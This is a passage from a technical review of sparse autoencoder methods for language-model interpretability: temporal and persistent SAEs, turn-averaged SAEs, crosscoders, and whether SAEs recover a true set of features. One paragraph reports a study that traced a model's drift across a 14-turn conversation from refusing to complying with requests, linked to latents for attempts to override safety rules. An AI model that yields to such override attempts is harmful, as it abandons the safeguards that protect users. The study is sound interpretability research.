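| Temporal | Bhalla and colleagues | Pythia | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Temporal | Luo and colleagues | Pythia | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Temporal | Bhalla and colleagues | Gemma | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Temporal | Luo and colleagues | Gemma | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Persistent | Luo and colleagues | Pythia | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Persistent | Luo and colleagues | Gemma | 0.03 | 0.18 |

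For the Temporal SAE, Luo and colleagues' results match those of Bhalla and colleagues exactly on Gemma, but the order is reversed on Pythia. Swapping Luo and colleagues' two Pythia values would nearly reproduce the original result, so a labelling error is possible. However, an earlier version of their paper also found larger jumps in the inner latents of a Matryoshka SAE on Pythia (0.25, compared with 0.12 for the outer latents), where Bhalla and colleagues had found almost no difference.

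Luo and colleagues trained their own copies of the SAEs, which may differ from the ones Bhalla and colleagues released. The evaluation texts may also have differed in length, which affects a score based on the largest jump, although this alone would not easily reverse the order. Scoring both sets of SAEs on the same texts would show whether the difference in results comes from training or evaluation.

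Luo and colleagues also found that empirical persistence did not clearly separate the Temporal SAE's two groups of latents. The contrast term affects the encoder and compares nearby tokens, while empirical persistence follows the decoder direction for up to 512 tokens. A latent could therefore learn to fire smoothly even if its decoder direction fades from the activations no more slowly than others. But if the high-level latents in their Pythia copy were the less smooth group, the contrast term may not have worked as intended there, and the persistence result for that copy would be weak evidence about the original.

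In another comparison, the Persistent SAE did better mainly because of its memory. On the sequence of four sentences from different exam subjects, the Temporal SAE's high-level code was more similar within subjects than across them by 0.14. The gap was much larger for the slow latents' states, but only 0.03 without the memory. So the Temporal SAE separated the subjects better when both methods used only the current token's code, at least on this sequence.

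### Trained smoothness and learned timescales

The Temporal SAE's loss trains its high-level latents to change little between neighbouring tokens, so their smoothness shows that the training worked and is not a discovery about the language model. The subject probes are more informative because the training used no subject labels. They show that signals shared by neighbouring tokens often concern the subject of a text.

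The smoothness of the Persistent SAE's states is also weak evidence about the model. With λ = 0.9, a jump from 0 to 5 in the token code changes the state by at most 0.5, so even a latent that fired at random would have a fairly smooth state. To check this, Luo and colleagues also scored the token codes. The slow latents' token codes scored 0.21 in Pythia and 0.26 in Gemma, which is less smooth than standard SAEs, so the smoothness of their states comes from the averaging.

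The learned timescales are better evidence, since training favored slow latents only when they improved reconstruction. They also agree with a measure taken from the activations. But λ could also rise because memory gives the decoder more non-zero entries to use. The limit of about 20 active latents applies to the token code, while the state also keeps remnants of earlier codes, so it has about 480 non-zero entries per token in Pythia and 560 in Gemma.

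This side benefit seems small. When the decoder could use only the 20 largest entries, the Persistent SAE explained 92% of the variance in Pythia and 69% in Gemma, compared with 93% and 72% for BatchTopK. With 40 entries, it nearly matched its result with all entries. A stricter control would train a Persistent SAE on activations in shuffled order. If λ reflects continuity in the text, it should fall close to zero in this control, and any remaining memory would show how much the extra entries matter.

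The larger limitation is that the experiments did not test whether any latent's activation changes between two scenes of the same story or responds to the order of events. They show that both methods can make information about a text's subject easier to find. But algebra and European history use such different words that a latent could separate them through vocabulary alone, and every change of subject in these texts is also a join between two documents.

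Memory would also complicate a test of order. Across the four versions of the coat story, a slow latent for keys would have a higher state on the last sentence when the sentence before it mentions the key, even if the language model no longer represented the key. A test with a Persistent SAE should therefore use the token code or reset the state to zero just before the last sentence.

### Choosing between the methods

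The Temporal SAE is the better choice when a user needs broad latents but wants to encode each token separately, which is convenient for comparing large sets of texts. Bhalla and colleagues used one on pairs of chatbot responses in which people had chosen the less harmful one. The latents that differed most between chosen and rejected responses included some for crime and violence, but also some for quotations and formal language. The latter group led them to discover that the rejected responses were longer, averaging 49 tokens compared with 38, a bias that could mislead a model trained on the data.

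The Temporal SAE also suits comparisons of one model at different stages of training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) applied the same one throughout reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Easy problems mainly strengthened latents for direct answers and basic computation, while medium-difficulty ones also strengthened latents for multi-step reasoning. For steering, the published results favour the Temporal SAE over a Matryoshka SAE, but Luo and colleagues did not run the same test on the Persistent SAE.

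The Persistent SAE is more useful for following a single long text, especially when there are no labels to show which latents matter. Its λ values rank the latents by timescale and add only one parameter per latent. In a test of long-context monitoring, slow latents kept a usable signal about an earlier passage for longer than fast latents or standard SAEs. However, the SAE has to process the text in order, and a slow latent continues to reflect the previous subject for a while after the subject changes.

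If labelled examples are available and the only goal is to identify the subject, a probe on a running average of standard codes is simpler and had the highest AUC in the comparison on Gemma. A researcher looking for event boundaries could start with the Temporal SAE's high-level code or the Persistent SAE's token code. Both can change from one token to the next, whereas a slow latent's state would blur the boundary.

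## Encoding whole spans of text instead of single tokens

The Temporal SAE, the Persistent SAE and Temporal Feature Analysis all produce a code for every token, so a 500-token scene has 500 codes. Other methods describe a whole stretch of text with one code. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average a model's activations over one turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages. Temporal crosscoders keep the activations at neighbouring positions separate but describe them with shared latents.

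### What averaging favours

A turn-averaged SAE works like a standard SAE, except that it encodes and reconstructs the mean activation of a turn. Suppose that in a 100-token turn, the direction for "bakery scene" has strength 0.3 at every token, and the direction for one word has strength 10 at a single token. The scene averages 0.3 and the word averages 10/100 = 0.1, so averaging reduces the word from about 33 times the scene's strength to a third of it.

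Averaging the codes of a token-level SAE would not have the same effect as encoding the mean. Suppose that all 100 words are different, that each has strength 10 at its own token, and that TopK keeps one latent. A token-level SAE keeps the word at every token, so the scene latent is always zero, and so is its average. In the mean, the scene has strength 0.3 and each word has strength 0.1, so an SAE that encodes the mean keeps the scene.

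However, the mean depends on a signal's total strength, not on how long it lasts. If the name "Ruth" produces a signal of strength 10 at three of the 100 tokens, the mean is also 0.3. A latent that seems to describe a whole passage may therefore depend on a few repeated words, so it needs the same vocabulary controls as a token-level latent.

### Turn-averaged and token-level latents

Der and colleagues trained their SAEs on layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using the assistant's turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, with about 128 active at a time. Averaging reduced 266 million tokens to about 1.58 million training examples. They also trained a nested SAE, in which half of the latents must reconstruct the turn's mean and the full set must reconstruct each token.

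The table gives the squared error divided by the squared length of the input, so an SAE that always returned zero would score 1.

| SAE | Error on turn means | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Token-level | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The turn-averaged SAE reconstructs single tokens worse than returning zero would, so a researcher can't run it through a story token by token to see where its latents activate. The nested SAE is more suitable for this because it handles both single tokens and turn averages almost as well as the SAEs specialised for each.

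The turn-averaged latents mostly describe subject, style and behaviour, such as enthusiastic explanations of technical topics or outlines with Roman numerals. In one example, the assistant wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. A turn-averaged latent labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" was active, while the token-level latents described only digits and numerical reasoning. But the texts that activate this latent most strongly are nearly identical puzzles, so it may respond to the puzzle rather than the mistake. Changing the answer to the correct one, 88, and keeping the same wording would test this.

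Der and colleagues also ran a broader comparison on 2,000 turns held out from SAE training. Claude summarised each turn in 24 fields, including topic, tone and persona, and a language-model judge compared the labels of the active latents with these summaries. The judge chose the turn-averaged labels over those of the token-level latents with the highest peak values in 79.7% of cases. When it instead had to pick out the right turn from ten texts, it was correct 95.0% of the time with the token-level labels and 73.9% with the turn-averaged ones. This is consistent with averaging, which weakens the rare details that make a text easy to identify.

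The preference for turn-averaged labels depends partly on how the judge is set up. Their average win rate across all the alternatives was 49%, about chance, with one way of prompting the judge, and 63% to 83% with three other set-ups. They also scored slightly higher on a measure based on text embeddings, at 0.663 compared with 0.647 for token-level latents ranked by their summed values. The labelling procedure may also have helped, since the labelling model received whole turns for the turn-averaged SAE and individually marked tokens for the token-level one.

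None of the 24 fields covers which events occur or in what order. A set of latents could therefore score highly by describing a story's genre, tone and subject well, without encoding any of its plot.

Der and colleagues also encoded two documents, chosen by hand from about 50, as single spans. The documents were about 27,000 and 30,000 tokens long, roughly 150 times the length of the average training turn. For a financial document, the active latents covered shares, investment funds and macroeconomics. For a paper on drawing grass in computer graphics, they included latents for graphics, programming and deep learning. Deep learning seems doubtful because the paper's abstract describes a geometric method.

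### Attributing an output to parts of a long context

An attribution graph estimates which latents in earlier parts of a text influenced later latents and the model's output. Each latent is normally a separate node at every token and layer where it is active. With 128 active latents per token at each of four layers, a 250-token conversation has 128,000 nodes. If the conversation has ten turns and each turn is encoded once per layer, also with 128 active latents, the graph has 5,120 nodes.

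For a source latent A in one turn and a target latent B in the same or a later turn, Der and colleagues compute the weight of the link as:

weight = z_A × average over A's tokens of (d_A · gₜ)

Here z_A is A's value for the turn and d_A is its decoder direction. The gradient gₜ measures how a small change in the activation at token t affects B's score, averaged over B's turn. Suppose A has a value of 4 in a three-token turn, and the products d_A · gₜ are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their average is 0.2, so the weight is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

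To test the method, Der and colleagues wrote a prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions and asked eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. The paragraph on mathematics accounted for 6.2% of the attribution for a neutral question, and 0.8 percentage points more for "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" Across the eight questions, the intended paragraph gained 0.3 to 1.8 points, so the smaller graph gave similar results to the token-level SAE, where the gains were 0.4 to 1.9 points. The published figures cover only the intended paragraph, so another paragraph may have gained more.

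They also analysed a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. They traced the nonsense back to latents for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to latents for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. They selected the links in this chain by hand, and these influences inside the model may differ from the causes in the text.

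Directly changing the source latents had effects that agreed less closely with the predicted weights for turn-averaged latents than for token-level ones. Agreement also fell as conversations grew longer.

The same approach could treat each scene of a story as a span. When the model continues "The key was in the" with "coat", attribution should point to the scene where Ruth puts the key in her pocket. If it points to the latest scene that mentions the coat, the model may just be repeating a recent word. This test could show which event the model uses even if no latent has a label for it.

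### Order inside an average

Rearranging the activations after the model has computed them does not change their mean. If each activation represented only its own word, "Ruth gave Owen the coat" and "Owen gave Ruth the coat" would have the same mean. The means can differ in a real model because attention adds information about earlier words to each activation.

Averaging over a span can preserve a consequence of the order of events, as the two short coat stories show. Each has 18 tokens, counting full stops, and ends with "Owen took the coat." Suppose the model represents "Owen has the key" on the last five tokens with strength 1.8 if the coat was emptied before the key went in, and zero if it was emptied afterwards. The mean is then 5 × 1.8 / 18 = 0.5 for the first story and zero for the second, though it no longer shows when Owen got the key. In a 900-token chapter, the same five tokens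 would add only 0.01 to the mean.

A state that changes midway is harder to recover from the mean. Suppose the key is in the coat for the first half of a scene and in a drawer for the second half, and the model represents each location with strength 2 only while it is current. The strength for each location averages 1 over the scene, as it would if the key moved from the drawer to the coat. The mean could distinguish these scenes only if the model also represented the move itself or the key's earlier location.

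Another weakness of averaging is that it weights every token equally. Der and colleagues note earlier findings that models store a summary of a sentence at its full stop and information about a name at its last token. If a model stores the outcome of an event mainly at one full stop, averaging weakens that information just as it weakens information about a single word.

### Predicting the neighbouring passage

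*Beyond Token Scale* separates the effect of averaging from that of the training target. Its Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average activation of a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. Its Cross-Chunk SAE encodes the same average but predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, which the language model processed separately.

In a random sample of 1,000 latents from each dictionary, 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk latents had a consistent meaning beyond fixed phrases or punctuation, compared with 17.2% for a BatchTopK SAE. A Mean-Chunk latent detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cue words, while the Temporal SAE detected under 5%. But the Temporal SAE had the highest recall on the original passages across the kinds of reasoning tested, so cue words probably account for much of its success.

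This evidence is useful for studying stories, because a story can also describe an event such as hiding a key without using any characteristic word. But each test used one selected latent per kind of reasoning, and several token-level latents together might detect more.

The Cross-Chunk SAE was better at linking passages by subject. It found another passage from the same document 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. On a set of scientific papers, 70.6% of a paper's nearest neighbours in the Cross-Chunk codes came from the same field. Mean-Chunk and BatchTopK scored 66.6% and 66.7%, so the gain on this measure came from predicting the neighbouring chunk and not from averaging.

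That training target is poorly suited to capturing plot. It rewards latents for encoding what two passages share, such as characters and setting, and does little to train them to represent an event that occurs in only one. It also trains the same encoder and decoder to predict each chunk from the other. The input doesn't indicate whether the chunk to be predicted comes before or after it, so the SAE cannot learn separate predictions for the two cases.

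### From layers to positions

A crosscoder can preserve order because it does not average its inputs. Anthropic introduced the design for comparing layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, start from the fact that a feature can stay in the residual stream for many layers. Separate SAEs would learn a new latent for it at each layer, while a crosscoder gives all the layers one shared code:

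z = σ(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + E_Lx_L + e)

x̂ₗ = Dₗz + bₗ

Each layer has its own encoder matrix E and decoder matrix D, so a latent has one value across all layers but a different direction at each. The separate directions matter because Lindsey and colleagues found that directions often drift substantially between layers. On an 18-layer model, their crosscoder had a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but at large budgets it needed about twice as much compute to reach a given loss. They describe the work as preliminary.

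A temporal crosscoder applies this idea to neighbouring token positions, so x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations at successive tokens in a window. If a model represents the key with one direction at the word "key" and another at the words that follow, a single latent can cover both directions.

Separate matrices also allow a latent to respond to order. For example, suppose a window has two positions, one about putting the key in the coat and the other about emptying the coat, and each event has a strength of 1. A latent could add the first position's strength for "key put in" to the second position's strength for "coat emptied", then subtract 1.5. If the key goes in before the coat is emptied, the score is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the latent is active. In the reverse order, the score is 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 and the latent is inactive. The mean of the two positions is the same in both orders, with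 each event at strength 0.5.

A short window would miss most of a plot and would not span the forty-word gap before the baker's question. Lengthening the window requires another encoder and decoder matrix for each added position. A latent with fixed weights for each position might also fail if one extra sentence separated the events.

*Crosscoding Through Time* introduces temporal crosscoders and TempBench, a set of tests for temporal structure. Temporal crosscoders outperformed conventional and temporal alternatives in both synthetic settings and in two of the four real ones. The paper is probably from an ICML 2026 workshop, because its web address is formatted differently from those of the main-conference papers in Hugging Face's *icml 2026* dataset.

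They detected backtracking at a 40% higher rate than conventional SAEs and were 15% more effective at inducing it. Both figures are relative gains, and the abstract does not give the underlying rates, so the 40% gain could mean a rise from 50% to 70% or from 5% to 7%. The detection result would be more relevant to stories if it also held without cue words.

### Testing span-level latents on stories

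Span-level latents could reveal information that no single token's activation fully contains. One latent might represent an entire event, such as a character losing something, even if each sentence describes only part of it. A story would then become a short list of codes, one per scene, which is easier to compare than hundreds of token codes.

But a span-level latent can also combine information that the language model never combined. In the two-position example, the crosscoder itself detects that the key went in before the coat was emptied, and it could do so even if each activation represented only the current event. Such a latent would track the order of events in the text without being evidence that the model tracks it. The result on inducing backtracking is some evidence that temporal crosscoder latents can affect a model's behaviour, but it does not concern plot.

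No published study appears to have compared span-level latents with event boundaries or plot. The closest test used token-level latents on a reasoning text. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) grouped the codes of a Temporal SAE into states, which lasted 4.6 tokens on average, compared with 2.2 to 2.6 for the simpler baselines. The state changes did not line up with the phases of the reasoning. However, the test used a single sample, and the paper's own method for dividing the text produced at least one of the phases.

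To study event boundaries, a researcher would need spans shorter than the events. A 90-token story fits inside one 128-token chunk, and the chunk's single code cannot show where an event ends. With shorter spans, the codes of adjacent spans should differ more when readers mark a boundary between them than when both spans belong to one event. The spans should all be the same length, because averages over longer spans change less.

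The four versions of the coat story could also be used to test for order here. The researcher could average only over their shared last sentence, or place a crosscoder's window entirely inside it. Any difference between the codes must then come from context the language model has carried forward, not from the span-level method combining the events itself.

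## What the results say about a true set of features

Suppose a researcher searches an SAE for a latent that tracks the key through the coat story and finds none. If SAEs recover the features the model uses, this is evidence that the model has no such feature. But if an SAE learns only one of many workable dictionaries, an SAE from another training run might contain the latent.

### The hypothesis and its predictions

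The strong hypothesis is that every activation is a weighted sum of a few feature directions, and that only one set of directions makes this possible. Two sets count as the same if they differ only in the order of the features or in the lengths of the directions, with the weights rescaled to match.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a version of this. It assumes that each activation is exactly such a sum, that there are M features in total, that at most K are active on any input, and that no strengths are negative. The set of features is then unique under two further conditions. First, no combination of up to 2K directions can come close to cancelling out, because otherwise two different codes could give the same activation. Second, every group of K features must occur together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely. Under these conditions,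 any other dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly and avoids such cancelling needs at least K active latents on some inputs, and at least 2K if it has fewer than M latents.

Stories may not meet the condition about groups, because "Ruth has the key" and "Owen has the key" are never true at the same time. The theorem also concerns exact codes, while real SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained.

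If SAEs come close to the true set of features, runs with different seeds (the random numbers that set the starting weights) should find the same latents, and a larger dictionary should keep the latents of a smaller one and add rarer ones. A temporal prior should make some latents easier to learn without changing which ones are correct. No published study appears to have tested this last prediction by matching the latents of a temporally trained SAE one by one with those of a standard SAE.

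### Different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired latents across the two SAEs to maximize their average similarity, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

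EleutherAI found that only 42% of latents were shared between training runs, though it has also reported a figure of 53%. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a run appeared in none of the other eight.

Within one model, the shared fraction fell as the dictionary grew. A smaller fraction can still be a larger number of latents, since 30% of 131,000 is about 39,000 and 42% of 32,768 is about 14,000. A true set of features could produce this pattern if larger dictionaries recovered more of the set but also added more arbitrary latents.

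Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% do. They also compared several sparsity rules:

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
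|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.7% |

The unstable latents contributed little to the reconstruction or the model's predictions. Because unstable latents fire rarely, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones, but this still degraded both much less than removing the stable ones did. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents in the TopK SAE, but it levelled off at about 8%.

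Reproducibility also passes a control that automatic label scores fail. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, but the latents could still get high label scores.

Runs may differ partly because their latents use different axes to describe the same region. The unstable latents spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of that region in one run also fitted the other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs almost always recovered the other 80, but a latent for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many sets of axes describe a plane equally well, so each run can produce a different set. In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents covered about 60% of the available dimensions, so finding the same region across runs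 is much weaker evidence of agreement than finding the same latents.

The results are mixed on whether latents for story structure would be stable. The word "phrase" appeared in 32% of the automatic labels for stable latents and 4% of those for unstable ones, while "substring" appeared in 11% and 39%. Latents that respond to more than a fragment of a word seem more likely to be stable. But stable latents also fired more than twice as often on average, and a latent for an object changing hands would fire rarely, so it may be less likely to be stable.

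### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from one into another. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size, including one for "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so it had missed some information altogether. This is compatible with a true set of features, of which larger SAEs recover more.

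Leask and colleagues' other experiment is harder to reconcile with a true set of features. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent SAE to see whether the first SAE's latents break down into simpler parts. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the labels of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent could also contain something specific to Einstein.

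Peng and colleagues reply with a proof that an SAE with the right sparsity should recover the most common features first, and that a larger SAE should keep these and add rarer ones. To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different data shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity.

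These results are strong evidence against the view that latents are arbitrary. They don't explain the disagreement between seeds, because Peng and colleagues did not vary the seed. They also can't be used to test whether a latent switches on and off from token to token, because each vector represents a whole text.

The proof also guarantees little for rare events, because it covers only features that are common compared with the combined frequency of all features ranked, by frequency, beyond the dictionary's size. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows with the square root of the dictionary size, so quadrupling the dictionary size only doubles that number. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the proof guarantees, but common features still have the advantage.

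### When one feature implies another

Even if a true set of features exists, SAEs could consistently learn the wrong one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built activations from four known features at right angles and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE merged the two into one latent, and the latent for the more general feature stopped firing when both occurred.

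As in the "shut bakery" example, the L1 penalty favours merging two features into one latent. If the general feature is "starts with S" and the specific one is the word "short", each with strength 1, separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ and a merged latent only 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect.

The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B, where one latent fired on most tokens that start with "S" but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" carried the information about its first letter instead. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

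Every seed may learn the merged dictionary because it has the lower loss, so agreement between seeds is not enough to show that a dictionary is correct. The L1 penalty, which rewards merging, also gave the most stable latents in GPT-2. In stories, one fact often implies another. For example, "Owen has the key" implies that the story has a key, so a latent for the key might switch off when a latent for Owen's having it switches on.

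Chanin and colleagues conclude that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE will not solve the problem. Peng and colleagues predict that a large enough SAE with enough active latents will recover both features. They disagree partly because they make different assumptions about the features' strengths. In the toy model, both features always have strength 1, so a merged latent fits perfectly. If instead the general feature has strength 1 and the specific one has strength 2, a merged latent strong enough for the specific feature also supplies the general feature at strength 2. The general latent would need a value of −1 to correct this, but SAEs don't allow negative values. Peng and colleagues assume that such cases occur, so merging causes reconstruction errors.

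Their data show the predicted recovery in at least one example. In a 512-latent SAE, a latent for the prefix "a" covered 88–100% of cases in each of four subgroups, such as "ab" and "ap". With 2,048 latents, coverage fell to 24–39% in three of the subgroups, and with 131,072 it was back to at least 93% in all four. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest one, so it was probably caused by too tight a limit on active latents. Repeating this comparison on the activations of single tokens, where Chanin and colleagues found absorption, would show which conclusion holds there.

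### What theory guarantees

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) derives an optimal solution for a simplified SAE, without biases or a sparsity penalty, and shows that it does not generally return the true features. In one example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. The activation is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

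Here, strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce exactly the same activation as the original strengths, so no method could recover the originals from the activation. The example falls outside the theory of Peng and colleagues, which excludes directions that cancel out.

Cui and colleagues prove full recovery in the limit where almost no input contains more than one feature. An activation in "Owen took the coat" probably represents a person, an object and an action at once. The proof doesn't cover that case, though recovery could still be possible.

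Other results allow several active features but require near-perfect conditions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a proof that a TopK SAE has a unique dictionary, up to order and scale, if it reconstructs every activation exactly with the right number of latents. The SAEs that Lubana and colleagues trained on Gemma don't meet this condition, because they left more than a fifth of the variance unexplained.

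An SAE with a correct dictionary may still produce incorrect codes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that finding the sparse code for an activation is itself a hard problem, and that an SAE's nearly linear encoder may be too simple to solve it. A latent could then have the right direction but fire on the wrong tokens, which is especially harmful in a study of events.

### Each design finds the geometry it assumes

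Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that the encoder's design determines which features an SAE can isolate. A latent with an L1 penalty or JumpReLU fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a feature only if such a boundary separates the feature from everything else. TopK latents compete with one another, which suits features that differ in angle, but fixing K means assuming that all features need the same number of dimensions.

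Suppose a model represents rain along one direction, with strength 0 for dry weather, 2 for drizzle and 6 for a downpour. A latent with a threshold of 4 isolates downpours, but no threshold isolates drizzle, because any latent that fires at 2 along this direction also fires at 6. An encoder that measures distance to a stored example at 2 could isolate drizzle.

Hindupur and colleagues designed such an encoder, called SpaDE, and compared it with standard ones on artificial clusters in two dimensions. For a cluster that no flat boundary could separate, the best L1 and JumpReLU latents had F1 scores of at most 0.5, while SpaDE reached 1. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension.

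The experiments support the argument, but they use mutually exclusive features, and a story usually has many features at once. SpaDE also succeeded on data with the properties it was designed for, and Hindupur and colleagues don't claim it is the best choice in general.

The same argument applies to temporal structure. The Temporal SAE suits properties that neighbouring tokens share, and the Persistent SAE suits signals that fade gradually, so each model's latents partly reflect its design.

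### Features as curved shapes

Some features may be curves or surfaces rather than single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* finds these shapes in the layer 19 activations of Llama-3.1-8B for properties that vary continuously, such as age, temperature and colour. Moving an activation gradually between the average positions for two values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly, which indicates that the model uses these shapes.

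An SAE could represent such a shape with a small, fixed group of latents whose directions span it, or tile it with latents that each cover one patch. The five SAE designs in the study did something in between. They used more latents than the shape has dimensions, and the latents covered overlapping patches. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on years with the same final digit, and others marked the decade.

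Tiling would also explain some of the disagreement between seeds, because two runs can divide a circle at different points and reconstruct it equally well. Tiling might also take up latents that could otherwise represent events. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) suggests that SAEs can lower their loss slightly by adding latents to a shape they already represent, which leaves fewer for rarer features.

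Peng and colleagues reply that curves don't rule out a true set of directions. If one feature has strength cos θ and another has strength sin θ, their sum traces a quarter circle as θ goes from 0 to 90 degrees, even though each feature has a fixed direction. They also report that small sets of latents recover the curved arrangements of dates and colours in embedding models. In that case the list of directions is correct, but no single latent represents the date.

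This affects how researchers look for related latents. In the Llama study, comparing decoder directions failed to group the latents of one shape together, but statistics on which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked better. A latent for an early stage of a search and one for a late stage might never fire on the same token, which would be a reason to study them as a pair.

### Why a search for plot might fail

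If no latent follows the plot, the model may lack the information, the dictionary may miss it, or the information may lie in a curved shape that many latents share. The four versions of the coat story could help separate these explanations, if researchers tried to read off who has the key from the activations in the last sentence:

| Explanation | Linear probe | Best single latent | Group of latents | Small non-linear probe |
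|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the information | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The dictionary misses it | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| It lies in a curved shape | Partly succeeds or fails | Covers some cases | May succeed | Succeeds |

De Langis and colleagues trained probes on contradictory stories, and their results are some evidence against a general lack of information. However, the probes may have detected surprise, and they did not test the order of events.

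A non-linear probe, like a span-level latent, could combine facts that the model keeps separate, such as "the key is in the coat" and "Owen took the coat". Changing the activation and checking the model's next words would show whether the model uses the combined fact.

The natural way to test a curved shape is with a quantity that changes gradually, such as how close Ruth is to finding the key. Researchers could move the activation along the curve or in a straight line between the same endpoints. If the shape matters, only the curved path should produce sensible intermediate continuations.

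### How time could help identify features

Independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers separate signals from mixtures of them, gives a reason to think temporal training could find true features where standard training cannot. Suppose an activation contains a rotated mixture of two unrelated signals, each following a bell curve with variance 1. If the samples are independent, every rotation gives the same round cloud of points, so the data can't be used to identify the original axes.

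Order in time can break the tie. Let the first signal have a correlation of 0.9 with its value one token earlier, as a scene's setting might, and the second a correlation of 0.1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the mixtures u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. The correlation between u at one token and v at the previous token is:

(0.9 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.4

The corresponding correlation is zero for the original signals. Only the original axes have this property, so a method that searches for it recovers the signals. If each signal had a correlation of 0.9 with its own earlier values, the corresponding correlation would be zero for every rotation, and information about time would not help recover the signals.

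*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) extended this kind of result to non-linear mixtures, using signals whose statistics change from one stretch of time to the next. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (Klindt et al., 2020) used signals that mostly change little and occasionally jump.

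Language meets some of the assumptions. Lubana and colleagues found that activations depend on earlier ones and that their statistics change over a text. Many story properties also stay constant and then change abruptly, as the key's location does. But the signals must be independent, and in a story they cause one another, as when the bakery stays shut because Owen has the coat. The mixing must also be reversible, which usually requires at least as many dimensions as signals, and in superposition there are fewer. Finally, two features that last equally long may remain mixed.

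The theorem by Peng and colleagues shows that sparsity can identify features without temporal information. Temporal information would be most useful where sparsity fails, such as in the regions where SAEs trained from different seeds learn different axes. This could be tested directly by training SAEs with a temporal prior from many seeds, once on activations in their natural text order and once on activations in shuffled order. If temporal information helps, the natural order should give latents that are more stable across seeds. Smoothness alone would not be evidence that it helps, since a prior can make SAEs from every seed learn the same wrong features.

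### Models with a known hidden state

No one has a list of true features to check against for language, but artificial processes provide one. A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes at random and produces a visible token at each step. An observer who knows the rules can calculate the probability of each state, called a belief, and update it after every token.

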